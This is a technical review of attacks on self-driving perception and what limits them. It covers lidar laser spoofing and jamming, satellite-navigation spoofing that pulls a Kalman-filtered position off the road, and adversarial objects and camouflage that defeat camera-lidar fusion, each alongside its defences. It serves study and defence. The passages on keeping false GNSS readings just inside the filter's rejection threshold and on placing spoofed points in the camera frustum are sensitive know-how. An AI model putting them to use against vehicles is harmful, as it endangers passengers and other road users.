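This was the first attack on the lidar of a real vehicle controlled by driving software. It was a demonstration, though, with no success rate over repeated runs, and it doesn't show that the attack would cause a crash at 60 km/h. The vehicle had an older Velodyne lidar without the newer protections, and a simple detector that groups neighbouring points. The vehicle's low speed made aiming easier but meant the attack had to last longer. At 5 km/h, the vehicle takes five seconds to cover seven metres and can stop within about 15 centimetres of braking, so the inflatable car had to stay hidden almost until contact.

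The device turned only from side to side, so the attack also needed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. Against fingerprinting lidars, the attacker also had to know enough about the scan to tell roughly when it would cross the target. According to the team's conference slides, the device cost $2,300, plus about $10,000 for laboratory equipment, and took considerable engineering effort. That is far more than a sticker costs, and the attacker has to be near the road when the vehicle passes or leave the equipment there.

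Autoware is also not commercial robotaxi software. Robotaxis usually have several lidars as well as cameras and radar, and Waymo uses its own lidars, which researchers cannot buy. The researchers acknowledge that such vehicles may have countermeasures they don't know about. More lidars would not necessarily protect a vehicle, because makers tend to avoid overlapping scans, which interfere with each other, so only one lidar may cover each area. Before publishing, the team informed five lidar suppliers and eight self-driving companies. One carmaker asked for more time to investigate, but the results of such investigations are not public.

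### Making the sensor harder to deceive

A longer fingerprint would be harder to spoof because the attacker would have to match more gaps between pulses. But eye safety limits how much light a lidar may emit in a given time, so if it fires N pulses per measurement, each can have only 1/N of the power. According to Sato's 2023 study, this reduces the range by a factor of roughly √N. A lidar that reaches 200 metres with two pulses per measurement would reach only about 100 metres with eight. Makers could use a wavelength that is safer for the eye, such as 1,550 nanometres, or look for fingerprints that need fewer pulses. They could also accept only smaller timing errors, which would force the attacker to fire faster.

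Timing randomisation involves no such trade-off with range or eye safety, and the study recommends it for all future lidars. However, both features were developed to deal with ordinary interference. Passing a test with many lidars operating side by side shows that a sensor tolerates stray pulses, but it is little evidence that the sensor can withstand a laser that follows it and fires at the moment it scans a pedestrian.

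Some lidars use a continuous beam of changing frequency instead of pulses. They compare the returning light with the outgoing beam to measure both an object's distance and, through the Doppler shift, its speed along the beam. The system can then check whether the two agree. If a car drives at 60 km/h towards a real wall, the wall's points should show a closing speed of 16.7 metres per second and come 1.67 metres nearer every tenth of a second. An attacker would have to fake both, which should make injection harder, but the check cannot measure the speed of points that have disappeared. Sato and colleagues did not test lidars of this type, so their measurements do not show how well the check works in practice.

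Software can also detect an attack in progress. Flooding leaves a patch of random points that rarely occurs in normal driving, and Sato's team expects it to be easy to recognise. Unlike a stickered sign or a dirty patch on the road, flooding therefore gives the vehicle a realistic chance of noticing that something is wrong. If the maker includes a working lidar among the conditions of the operational design domain (ODD), the vehicle can slow down or stop when it detects that this condition no longer holds. But an attacker can use the same response to stop vehicles at will, which is dangerous on a fast road.

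Cao and colleagues proposed two detectors for their own removal attack. The better one, which checks the horizontal angles of the points, caught every attack in their tests and raised a false alarm in 0.02% of normal cases. If that rate applies to each scan, a lidar that scans ten times a second would raise a false alarm about every eight minutes. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. The removal attack leaves an empty slice in the scan, while flooding fills it with noise. A car would therefore probably need a separate check for each.

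### Recovering a jammed scene

Detecting a jamming attack does not reveal the objects hidden by the noise. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, tried to recover them from data that lidars normally discard. For each measurement, the sensor records the strength of the incoming light over time, keeps one peak, and throws away the rest. The discarded data often still contains the true echo as a smaller peak.

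The method works on lidars that fire several lasers at once, as many modern ones do. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it produces the same pattern in every receiver, while real echoes differ because each laser hits a different part of the scene. A neural network called PULSAR-Net compares the receivers' signals and removes the peaks that come from the attack. The lidar then picks its peaks from what is left. In simulation on one dataset, the network recovered 83% to 87% of the points, compared with at most 39% for simply subtracting the average pattern and about 3% with no defence.

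The team built the method into a lidar developed with a major supplier and attacked it with a real laser. Although the network had trained only on synthetic attacks, it recovered 92% of the vehicles that the attack had erased when the lidar was stationary, and 73% when it was moving at speeds of up to 30.5 km/h. Without the method, detection was close to zero. Missing about one in four of these vehicles while moving is a serious failure rate, but a car that recovers most of the scene can slow down much more safely than one that recovers almost none of it.

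PULSAR-Net processed about 32 scans a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, which is fast enough for driving if a car can carry similar hardware. Existing lidars would also have to make their raw signals available to it. The researchers varied the timing of the attack pulses in training to prepare the network for less regular attacks, but the physical tests used a known flooding attack, not one designed to defeat the network.

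Developers can use simulated attacks to test driving software against laser spoofing without building a laser. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar perception, provides both injection and removal attacks. Its roadside attacker synchronises with the lidar using published scan patterns, which is realistic for older sensors but much less so for those with random timing. Results from the benchmark may therefore not carry over to the lidar in a particular car.

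### False points that mislead a vehicle about its position

Vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are. The software matches each new scan against earlier ones, or against a map, and calculates how far the vehicle has moved. False points can distort the match even if they don't look like an object. In places with many distinctive features, such as city streets, the real points usually outweigh the false ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this advantage by changing the shape and position of the injected points over time to mislead the matching.

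Nagata and colleagues also built a defence that compares the movement implied by the lidar scans with the movement measured by the vehicle's inertial sensors. If the scans suggest that the vehicle is sliding sideways but the sensors measure no such movement, the software can treat the scans as unreliable. They report that this defence, which uses sensors that autonomous vehicles commonly have already, detected the attacks and reduced the position error.

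An attacker can also mislead the software with a mirror instead of a laser. In *MirrorDrift* (2026), a moving mirror reflected the lidar's own pulses, creating false points and shifting the estimated position by up to 6.03 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. The lidar was the AT128, the model with fingerprinting used in the high-speed tests. Fingerprinting can confirm that a pulse came from the lidar, but not that it travelled in a straight line. Comparison with inertial sensors might expose a sudden shift, but a slow one would be harder to detect because position estimates from inertial sensors also drift over time.

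## False satellite navigation signals

Most driverless vehicles estimate their position by combining lidar map matching with satellite navigation, so an attacker can also shift that estimate by transmitting false satellite signals. This leaves nothing on the road for a driver or an investigator to see.

### How a receiver calculates its position

A satellite receiver works with two kinds of information, as ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) explains. The navigation message contains data sent by each satellite, including its orbit and the time. The ranging measurement is the time the signal takes to arrive, which the receiver multiplies by the speed of light, c, to get a distance. The receiver's own clock is cheap and wrong by some unknown amount b, so the distance it measures to satellite i is

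ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

where x is the receiver's position and sᵢ the satellite's. Three coordinates and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. As with lidar, tiny timing errors matter, and one of a hundredth of a microsecond is enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

For a long time, civil satellite navigation signals were easy to imitate because their format is public and they carried no proof of their origin. They are also very weak after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with signals in the same format. If the false signals arrive with the timing that real ones would have at another location, the receiver calculates that location as its position.

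ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) distinguishes jamming from spoofing by what happens to the blue dot on a phone's map. Under jamming, noise drowns out the satellites and the dot disappears. Under spoofing, the dot stays on the map but in the wrong place. A jammed vehicle therefore at least has a chance to notice that it has lost a sensor. A third method, meaconing, captures real signals and rebroadcasts them. This adds the same delay to every signal, so the delay is absorbed into the clock term b and the receiver reports the position of the attacker's aerial.

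### How a Kalman filter weighs its sensors

Driving software usually combines satellite positions, inertial sensor readings and lidar map matches in a Kalman filter, which weights each source by its certainty. The filter keeps an estimate of the vehicle's position, x, and a variance, P, the square of the estimate's typical error.

In one dimension, such as the position across the road, each cycle has two steps. The filter first uses the inertial sensors to predict how far the vehicle has moved. This gives a predicted position x⁻ and a larger variance P⁻, since every prediction adds some error. When a satellite or lidar position z arrives, with variance R, the filter updates its estimate:

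K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R)

x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻)

P = (1 − K)P⁻

K is the share of the difference between the prediction and the new reading that the filter accepts. It is close to zero when the prediction has little uncertainty, so the reading barely changes the estimate, and it approaches one as that uncertainty grows, so the estimate moves most of the way to the reading.

Most filters also reject readings that are implausibly far from the prediction. A common test discards z if

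(z − x⁻)²/(P⁻ + R) > 3.84

which would throw out about 5% of genuine readings. An attacker therefore does best with a false reading just inside the limit, and the most that one such reading can move the estimate is 1.96P⁻/√(P⁻ + R). The table shows what this means for satellite readings with a typical error of 10 centimetres.

| | Confident filter | Unsure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the prediction | 2 cm | 30 cm |
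| Share of the disagreement accepted (K) | 4% | 90% |
| Largest disagreement that passes the test | 20 cm | 62 cm |
| Largest shift from one false reading | 0.8 cm | 56 cm |

The prediction is 15 times less certain in the second case, but a false reading can move it about 70 times as far.

Lidar normally corrects the error caused by false satellite positions. Apollo receives five lidar positions for every satellite position. If each one removes half of the remaining error, only 3% is left when the next false reading arrives. If fog or an outdated map makes the lidar matching less certain, and each update removes only a tenth, 59% is left and the next false reading adds to it. Once the estimate is far enough from the truth, the correct lidar positions fail the plausibility test, and the filter rejects them and follows the false satellite positions.

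### Pulling a fused position off course

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this effect in Apollo's localisation software and named it take-over. They chose Apollo because it had the only publicly available filter of production quality. Its typical error was 5.4 centimetres, the lowest among localisation papers at the main robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019.

The researchers first tested how far spoofing could shift a vehicle's estimated position. They replayed sensor data from a four-minute drive in Sunnyvale, California, and searched for the ten false satellite readings, one a second, that would shift the estimate farthest. In 76% of the ten-second windows, fusion kept even the most effective sequence from shifting it by 0.9 metres, the distance that would take a car off a local road. With artificial data free of sensor noise, the largest shift was under 8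 centimetres.

But in 14% of the windows the shift exceeded two metres, and it grew exponentially. The odds of a take-over were about 21 times higher when the filter's initial estimate was highly uncertain, and 12 times higher when the lidar matching was. These periods of uncertainty came from ordinary sensor noise and software inaccuracy. An attacker cannot cause them, or see inside the car to know when they occur.

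An attacker who can follow the car can wait for a vulnerable moment. In the attack that Shen and colleagues designed, the attacker applies a small false offset and increases it only if the car begins to drift in its lane. As with false signs that a car remembers, the attacker needs to succeed only once. If 14% of ten-second windows were vulnerable, independently of each other, a two-minute pursuit would have an 84% chance of including at least one.

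A false position shifts the car in the opposite direction. If the software calculates that a centred car is a metre too far right, it steers the car a metre to the left. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the position estimate had moved far enough to put the car off the road or into the oncoming lane. They used six recordings, one from Apollo and five from a South Korean dataset, and assumed that the attacker could follow the car for two minutes.

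| | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Shift needed on a local road | 0.9 m | 2.4 m |
| Shift needed on a highway | 1.9 m | 2.9 m |
| Average success, best settings for each recording | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Average success, settings chosen from other recordings | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Random false positions (one recording) | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Successful attacks took about 30 seconds on average. The fourth row is the fairer estimate of what a real attacker could expect, because nobody can know the best settings for a drive in advance. Other test conditions made the attack harder. The Korean recordings had no map that Apollo could use, so the team assumed a lidar locator that always gave the true position. The team also picked the local drives on which the filter's uncertainty was lowest.

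A recording can't respond to steering, so the team also fed Apollo's steering corrections back into the data from the Californian drive. The success rates barely changed, at 97.0% and 93.9%. In a simulator running all of Apollo, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The team did not test the attack on a real car, because of the cost and because broadcasting false satellite signals is illegal. The attack also requires tracking the victim's position from a moving vehicle to within a few centimetres. The researchers argued that another self-driving car could do this, but they did not try it. When they tripled the expected tracking errors, success fell to 84% and 74%.

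The two other filters tested, both built for general robotics, are weak evidence that the problem is widespread. The attack succeeded against them every time, but random false positions also pushed the estimate off the road in more than 95% of cases, which suggests that those filters were unstable. No public information shows whether the filters in today's robotaxis have the weakness.

### A Tesla that took the wrong exit

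Regulus Cyber, an Israeli company that sells protection against spoofing, ran the best-known test on a real car a year earlier. It spoofed a Tesla Model 3 that was using Navigate on Autopilot, a driver assistance feature that follows a route along a highway and takes the exits. The car was three miles from its planned exit but reacted as if the exit were 500 feet away, according to Carrier Management (2019). It braked abruptly, signalled and turned off the highway.

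Tesla called Regulus's claims marketing and said "we do not have any safety concerns" related to them. It also objected that Regulus had fixed an antenna to the car's roof. However, Ars Technica's *Claims of Tesla hack wide of the mark* (2019) notes that an attacker willing to break the law could do without the antenna, which let Regulus use very little power and so avoid disrupting other receivers nearby.

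Ars Technica made the better objection that the car took a wrong turning but stayed on a real road, and compared the attack to giving a driver the wrong map. Tesla, Uber and Cruise all told the outlet that satellite positioning helps their cars choose a road, while cameras and other local sensors determine where the road is. Shen and colleagues describe the opposite arrangement in Apollo, whose perception software only detected obstacles and relied on the localisation software to detect that the car was leaving its lane. Both accounts can be right, because a false position that sends a car with local road sensing to the wrong place can drive a car running Apollo into a barrier.

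Even a car of the first kind may take its speed from the map. Regulus told a US government advisory board that its test car had accelerated to 100 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and slowed to 50 km/h on a 100 km/h road. RNTF's *'We spoofed a Tesla and really scared our co-worker!'* (2019) lists these results. RNTF is an advocacy foundation that discloses that Regulus supports it. Regulus gave no success rates and has a product to sell, but its claims are plausible because a car that locates itself on the wrong road will apply that road's speed limit. According to Regulus, Tesla said privately that it would introduce safeguards.

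A driver offers little protection against false directions. Carrier Management also reports a 2018 experiment in which 38 of 40 people followed directions from a spoofed navigation system. Curtis Zeng, one of the researchers, said the threat grows with the level of automation, because it depends on what the car can do without the driver's approval.

### Interference with aircraft and ships

Aircraft and ships encounter satellite navigation interference every day, whereas nearly all the evidence on stickers, projections and lasers comes from researchers. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 67% more reports of jamming in 2025 than in 2023, and nearly three times as many reports of spoofing. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) wrote that users, including airlines, were experiencing position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it, especially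 around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

Latvia was still recording hundreds of GPS disruptions in its airspace in June 2026, according to BNN's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026). The European aviation safety agency, EASA, told crews in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) that such disruptions were "no longer isolated events", but added that flying was not becoming unsafe.

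Totals are hard to compare because they count different things. The UN's aviation agency recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, while a workgroup estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in one month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). Spoofing is also harder to count than jamming. EASA detects jamming from the position-quality score that aircraft broadcast, which runs from 0 (uncertain by more than 20 nautical miles) to 11 (within 7.5 metres). Jamming lowers this score, but a spoofed aircraft may still report a high one.

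An Airbus A319 of the Romanian airline Dan Air seems to have received false GPS signals on 2 December 2025 while descending towards Bacău. According to preliminary data in BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, both GPS receivers reported faults several times. The navigation system still showed high accuracy when the aircraft was about four nautical miles to the right of the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline. The crew tried to regain the beam and received a terrain warning. They climbed to about 11,000 feet, asked air traffic control to direct them to the centreline, and landed safely. The newspaper Deșteptarea reports that the airline's own inquiry attributed the incident to spoofing and found no permanent fault in the aircraft. The Romanian authorities opened an official investigation.

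The crew recovered with help from the radio beam and a controller, both independent of satellite navigation. The terrain warning was not fully independent, because these warning systems rely on satellite positions, as IATA notes in a separate risk assessment. The Aviation Administration of Kazakhstan's *Mitigation of Consequences of Failures in GPS / GNSS* (2026) lists both false and missing "pull up" calls among the effects of interference.

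Navigation errors can also appear long after the jamming. On 19 August 2026 a French Bee Airbus A350 lost satellite navigation shortly after leaving Paris and met jamming over the Red Sea. During the descent to La Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, the crew noticed errors in distances from ground beacons and landed by sight, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HMIX operated by French Bee*. The investigation is not finished, so the link between the jamming and the later errors is uncertain.

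ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 ships suffered interference in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first. The figure comes from a company that sells monitoring equipment. On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground south of Jeddah after leaving its intended course. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* describes abnormal tracking data before the grounding. According to gCaptain, ships in the Red Sea had reported hours of interference the day before the grounding. Tracking companies, not an official inquiry, attributed the grounding to spoofing.

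None of these figures gives the rate for cars. Radio at these frequencies travels roughly in straight lines, so an aircraft at 10,000 metres can receive a ground transmitter up to about 360 kilometres away. A car can receive a transmitter on a ten-metre mast from up to about 16 kilometres away, and buildings and hills usually shorten that range. Interference does reach the ground, though. Euronews' *GPS-Ausfall über Polen* (August 2026) reported failures that left smartphones, drones and ships without reliable positions.

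### Signatures, checks and fallbacks

The most direct defence is to let the receiver verify who sent the signal. Since 24 July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have added a digital signature to their navigation message through a free service called OSNMA. A compatible receiver checks the signature with a public key that it downloads, so an attacker can no longer invent a navigation message for a Galileo satellite. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU must have a tachograph that uses the service, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The tachograph records driving times and plays no part in steering.

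A signature on a navigation message verifies its source but not how long it took to arrive, so an attacker can rebroadcast real signals with altered delays and the signature will still be valid. Signatures do make this attack harder, because the attacker cannot predict the next part of the message and has to relay it late, which a receiver with an accurate enough clock can detect.

A second Galileo service, the Signal Authentication Service, is meant to close the gap by encrypting the ranging signal itself. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, the receiver downloads encrypted copies of the expected signal and can unlock them only with keys that the satellites release later. The receiver therefore can't check a measurement until after making it, and a moving car needs to rely on its other sensors in the meantime. On 16 September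 2026, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway used it to find their position during deliberate spoofing. The service still has to pass validation in 2027.

Authentication also cannot restore a signal that a stronger one has overpowered. At best, the receiver rejects the false signals and has no position, so the spoofing has the same effect as jamming. A missing position is much less dangerous than a wrong one, but the vehicle still has to drive without satellite navigation.

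Receivers can also check for physical signs of spoofing. Real signals are faint and come from all over the sky, while false ones are often stronger and come from a single direction. A receiver with several antennas can measure the direction of a signal. Shen and colleagues caution that more advanced spoofers can evade such checks.

Comparing satellite positions with the inertial sensors' readings can expose false positions, just as it can expose false lidar points, but in both cases it can miss slow drift. If an accelerometer has a constant error of a, the position calculated from it is wrong by ½at² after t seconds. With an error of 0.01 m/s², that is half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. A false position that drifts more slowly than this looks the same as the inertial sensor's own error.

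The same growth in error makes the end of an outage dangerous. Suppose the car has driven for 20 seconds on inertial sensors alone and its position is uncertain by two metres. By the equations above, the filter would accept a satellite reading that was 3.9 metres wrong, more than the width of a lane, and shift its position estimate almost all the way to it. Aircraft have a related problem with equipment that keeps bad data, and the international pilots' federation, IFALPA (2026), recommends resetting an aircraft's systems on the ground after every flight with suspected interference. A driving system could require a returning satellite signal to agree with lidar or camera data for some time before the filter uses it.

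To address Apollo's weakness, Shen and colleagues suggest checking the car's estimated position against the lane lines in the camera image. A car heading off the road should cross a line that is still a metre away according to its position estimate. Many cars already have the necessary camera software, but in 2020 Apollo used it only to calibrate cameras, and Autoware, the open-source system in the lidar collision test, did not use it at all. The check has to allow for intended lane changes and worn paint, and an attacker can falsify lane lines too. Even when the check detects a problem, it does not give the car its correct position, so the car may be unable to find the hard shoulder and may stop in a live lane.

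IFALPA also wants aviation to keep its older ground-based radio aids, which gave the Dan Air crew a second way to find the runway. Roads have no such network, but a car can instead match its lidar or camera data against a map. This works least well on open roads with few landmarks, or in fog and rain, which already make the filter's estimates less certain.

### When interference becomes normal

If the maker of the hospital shuttle wants to run it in eastern Latvia, the description of the operational design domain (ODD) should include jamming of satellite signals. Jamming is common enough there to treat as a local condition, like fog, rather than as a rare act of malice.

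Jamming fits that framework well. The maker can test for it by driving the route with the satellite receiver switched off, or by taking the vehicle to an event such as Norway's Jammertest, where the authorities broadcast real interference. The results are good evidence because jamming affects the vehicle in much the same way regardless of who causes it or why. If the shuttle can complete its route or stop safely without satellites, the frequency of jamming no longer matters much.

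The alternative is to exclude affected areas from the domain, which works only if those areas don't move. On 9 November 2026, interference disrupted aviation in the Netherlands, far from the usual regions, and RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) suggests that the source was a ship. If vehicles respond to interference by stopping, a single transmitter would also stop every vehicle within range at once. Dozens of robotaxis halted in traffic could block ambulances.

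Spoofing is harder to treat as a condition. Much of the spoofing in the field would be easy for a car to detect. In the Red Sea, the false positions of ships jumped by an average of 6,300 kilometres in early 2025, according to figures from the maritime data company Windward cited by gCaptain. A filter that rejects readings more than 20 or 60 centimetres out will always discard such jumps, as long as lidar keeps its uncertainty low. A shuttle could drive through years of regional spoofing without an error, and its maker would have learned almost nothing about an attacker who follows it and keeps every false reading inside the limit.

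Frequent interference may even help that attacker. If the shuttle's satellite readings fail their checks several times a day, its operator will soon treat the alarms as routine, and engineers will be tempted to loosen the checks. In such a region, it is safer to give satellite readings less weight by raising R in the filter, so that the filter's estimate moves only a little towards them even when it is uncertain. However, the shuttle then depends more on its lidar and map, including on days when fog has made them unreliable.

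## Attacks on several sensors at once

Most attacks described so far target one type of sensor, and the usual reply is that the other sensors will correct the error. A sticker changes a sign's colours but hardly affects lidar, and a laser that corrupts lidar data usually leaves the camera image intact. How much protection the other sensors give depends on whether the sensors fail independently.

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. The chance that both miss the same obstacle is

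P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera missed)

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and the car misses an obstacle only when both sensors do. If the failures are independent, the car misses one obstacle in a million. If every obstacle that defeats the camera also defeats the lidar, the car misses one in 1,000, no better than with a single sensor. Even if only one obstacle in 100,000 defeats both sensors for a common reason, and the failures are otherwise independent, the car misses about 11 in a million instead of one.

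When a single cause defeats several safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Thick fog is an everyday example because it degrades both cameras and lidar. An attacker can search for such a cause and then create it on the road.

### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, software matches the objects found by the camera's detector with those found by the lidar's detector. It projects each lidar object into the camera image as a box and measures how much that box overlaps with the camera's boxes. The usual score is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two equal boxes offset sideways by half their width score 0.33. If the score is above a set threshold, the software treats the pair as one object. It follows further rules for objects that only one sensor has detected.

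In early fusion, the software can calculate which pixel each lidar point falls on and attach that pixel's visual information to the point, before running a single detector on the combined data. Many recent designs combine the data slightly later, after neural networks have extracted features from each sensor's data but before they detect any objects. Combining data before detection can be more accurate, because faint evidence from two sensors adds up, but it leaves no separate camera result to compare with the lidar's.

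Misleading camera data can make a camera-lidar model's output wrong even when the lidar data is correct. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) designed printed patches that affect only the camera and tested them on six camera-lidar models and one camera-only model, mostly using recorded drives. A patch attached to an object reduced the models' average confidence in detecting it from 0.73 to 0.16.

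A patch on the road was less reliable. It stopped one fusion model from detecting people and cars nearby but had no effect on another, and only two of the seven models were vulnerable to patches on the background. A vehicle's vulnerability therefore depends on how its maker combines the sensors as well as on how many there are.

### One shape that both sensors miss

An object's shape affects both the light that reaches a camera and the points that a lidar records. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this in a white-box attack on late fusion. They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and used an optimisation program to shift its surface by a few centimetres until neither detector found it. The result looked like a slightly damaged cone.

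The researchers inserted the objects into 100 recorded street scenes, seven metres ahead of the car, which they give as the braking distance at 25 mph. They counted a success only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining the two results could have detected it. The altered cones and benches went undetected in every scene, and the altered toy cars in 91% to 97%. Random dents of about the same size hid a cone in only 8% of scenes. As with randomly placed stickers on signs, tests with ordinary damage would therefore reveal little about the attack.

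The physical evidence is weaker. The team printed a full-size altered cube and drove a lidar past it, and Apollo's detector found it in one of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box. The researchers then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested the camera and lidar together on an altered cone at about one-seventh scale. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions, whereas at least one of them found a normal cone at 19. At full scale, those positions would be 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. A car at 25 mph could not stop in that distance, so the test does not show that the detectors would miss a real cone while the car still had room to stop.

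In simulation, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for a normal one every time. The researchers did not test the attack on a real self-driving car because of the cost and danger.

Defences helped only partly. The best of four filters that Cao and colleagues tried cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect. In a separate test with benches, retraining the camera's detector on altered objects cut the success rate to 69%.

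The more recent *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes a way to design such objects with less inside knowledge, using only the confidence scores that detectors output. An attacker would still need a similar detector to practise on, because they could not read the scores from a passing car.

Radar may not solve the problem, because an object's shape affects radar echoes too. According to Khan and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues showed in 2024 that specially made objects could interfere with a camera, lidar and radar at the same time, in experiments that included real-world tests.

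### False points that fit the camera's view

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the best evidence for fusion as a defense, although the study went on to defeat it. The study first simulated a laser that injected false lidar points without regard to what the camera would record. These attacks often fooled detectors that used lidar alone but succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion systems tested. The fourth was unreliable even without an attack, with nearly 40% of its detections false.

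The researchers then exploited the camera's inability to measure distance. The camera can determine a detected car's direction, but the car could be anywhere inside a frustum, a pyramid that spreads out from the lens through the edges of the car's image. False lidar points inside the frustum appear to belong to the detected car. In one example, a real car 25 metres away produced 238 lidar points. The researchers added 20 false points about seven metres behind it, and the fusion system placed the car at the false position.

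The study covered more than 75 million simulated attacks on seven detectors, four of which used fusion. When the real car was 15 to 40 metres away, at least one tested combination of the number and distance of false points produced a false object in nearly every scene. An attacker would not know the right combination in advance, so this figure overstates the success they could expect. However, the attack did not need precise aim within the frustum, and random clusters of points worked about as well as copies of real cars.

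The false points could also mislead the tracker if they were repeated over several scans. In one simulated highway scene, a second of spoofing made the car ahead appear to accelerate away, which would cause adaptive cruise control to speed up towards it. In another test, false points in front of a real car made Apollo brake hard and stop in its lane, even though its camera still detected the real car correctly.

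One check for spoofing looks for the gap in lidar points that should appear behind a solid object. It missed more than half of the frustum attacks on each fusion system and wrongly rejected at least 64% of real objects. Another check, LIFE, compares camera and lidar data directly. Hallyburton and colleagues accept that it is well suited to catching careless spoofing but argue, without having tested it, that it would miss false points lined up with a real object. LIFE's developers report a similar weakness.

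A check on distance is more likely to expose the false position. A car that fills the same part of the image from 32 metres as from 25 must be 28% larger, so a false position far from the true one implies an odd size. Radar measures distance directly. A stereo camera is less useful at this range because, with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, the disparity changes by only 0.7 pixels between the two distances.

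In a physical test, the team used a laser to place false points in line with a car and move them nearer and farther. The laser and the victim's lidar were both stationary, but this limitation matters less now that researchers have aimed lasers at a lidar moving at 60 km/h. The test used an old lidar, the VLP-16, and newer lidars with random timing would scatter the false points. The smallest typical error that Sato's team measured on these newer lidars was 1.5 metres, while the simulated clusters had a spread of half a metre or less, so the results may not apply to them.

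### Camouflage against several cameras

Some cars rely on a ring of cameras instead of combining cameras with lidar. Their software merges the images into a grid map of the surroundings as seen from above, then detects vehicles and other objects on it. Using several cameras gives wider coverage and some overlapping views, but it protects poorly against a single cause of error that affects them all, because the cameras all record the same paint and send their images to the same network.

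Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, designed a pattern that covers a whole car. They adjusted the pattern so that, around the car's position, the network's internal map of the scene was as similar as possible to its map of the same scene without the car. In simulation, the pattern reduced the accuracy score for detecting the car from 0.62 to 0.19 on the model used to design it.

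The researchers then wrapped a full-size Audi in the printed pattern and photographed it with six cameras from various distances and angles. The pattern hid the car in 50% of the cases where the design model had detected it in normal paint. On three other models, which the researchers treated as black boxes, the rate ranged from 42% to 64% and averaged 51%.

The test counted the car as hidden even when the detector found it but put it in the wrong place. A detection counted only if the predicted and true boxes scored at least 0.5 for overlap, so a perfectly sized box around a five-metre car would fail if it were 1.7 metres or more too near or too far. A driving system might still brake for a car detected in roughly the right place. The images were separate samples, so they do not show how often a tracker would lose the car, and no vehicle drove itself during the test. Lidar would probably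 detect the wrapped car, since the pattern does not change the car's shape, but the researchers did not test this.

Retraining restored much of the lost accuracy. After training on 500 examples of the camouflage, the design model scored 0.62 again, but one of the others recovered only from 0.29 to 0.48. Its score with normal paint was 0.72. Lyu and colleagues did not report testing a new pattern designed against the retrained models.

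### How little research covers fusion

Only seven of the 48 studies in the review by Khan and colleagues attacked fusion, and three of those interfered with only one type of sensor. Fifteen of the 48 included real-world tests. Sixteen proposed defences involving several sensors, often without evidence that the defence would stop the attack in question. Research on fusion attacks is scarce partly because researchers who attack two sensors have to synchronise two sets of equipment, and because carmakers rarely give them access to commercial fusion software.

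The reviewers also proposed their own attack, in which an infrared laser projects a false pedestrian for the camera while a second device injects matching lidar points. They simulated the attack rather than building it, by editing recorded data to show what the sensors would output if both parts worked. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) repeated this simulation in 400 scenes, and the detector registered 342 of the false objects (85.5%).

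This result is weak evidence about fusion. The detector was PointPillars, which the review lists as a lidar algorithm, and the researchers did not test the false lidar points without the camera image, so the image may have contributed nothing. They also took the objects from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, so a working detector ought to find them. A physical version would have to align both signals in space, and in time to within tens of milliseconds, and get enough infrared light through the filters fitted to car cameras.

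### When two sensors disagree

If the camera detects an object and the lidar does not, the car needs a rule for deciding which sensor to rely on. Every such rule makes some attacks harder and others easier.

| The car accepts an object if | Sensors an attacker must fool to hide a real object | Sensors an attacker must fool to create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| either of two sensors detects it | 2 | 1 |
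| both of two sensors detect it | 1 | 2 |
| at least two of three sensors detect it | 2 | 2 |

The three-sensor rule assumes that all three sensors can detect the object. Pedestrians often reflect radar weakly, so a strict vote could overrule a camera that has correctly detected one. It is better to weigh each missing detection by how surprising it is. If the camera reports a lorry 20 metres away and the lidar finds nothing there, that is strong evidence that something is wrong. A missing radar echo from a child is much weaker evidence.

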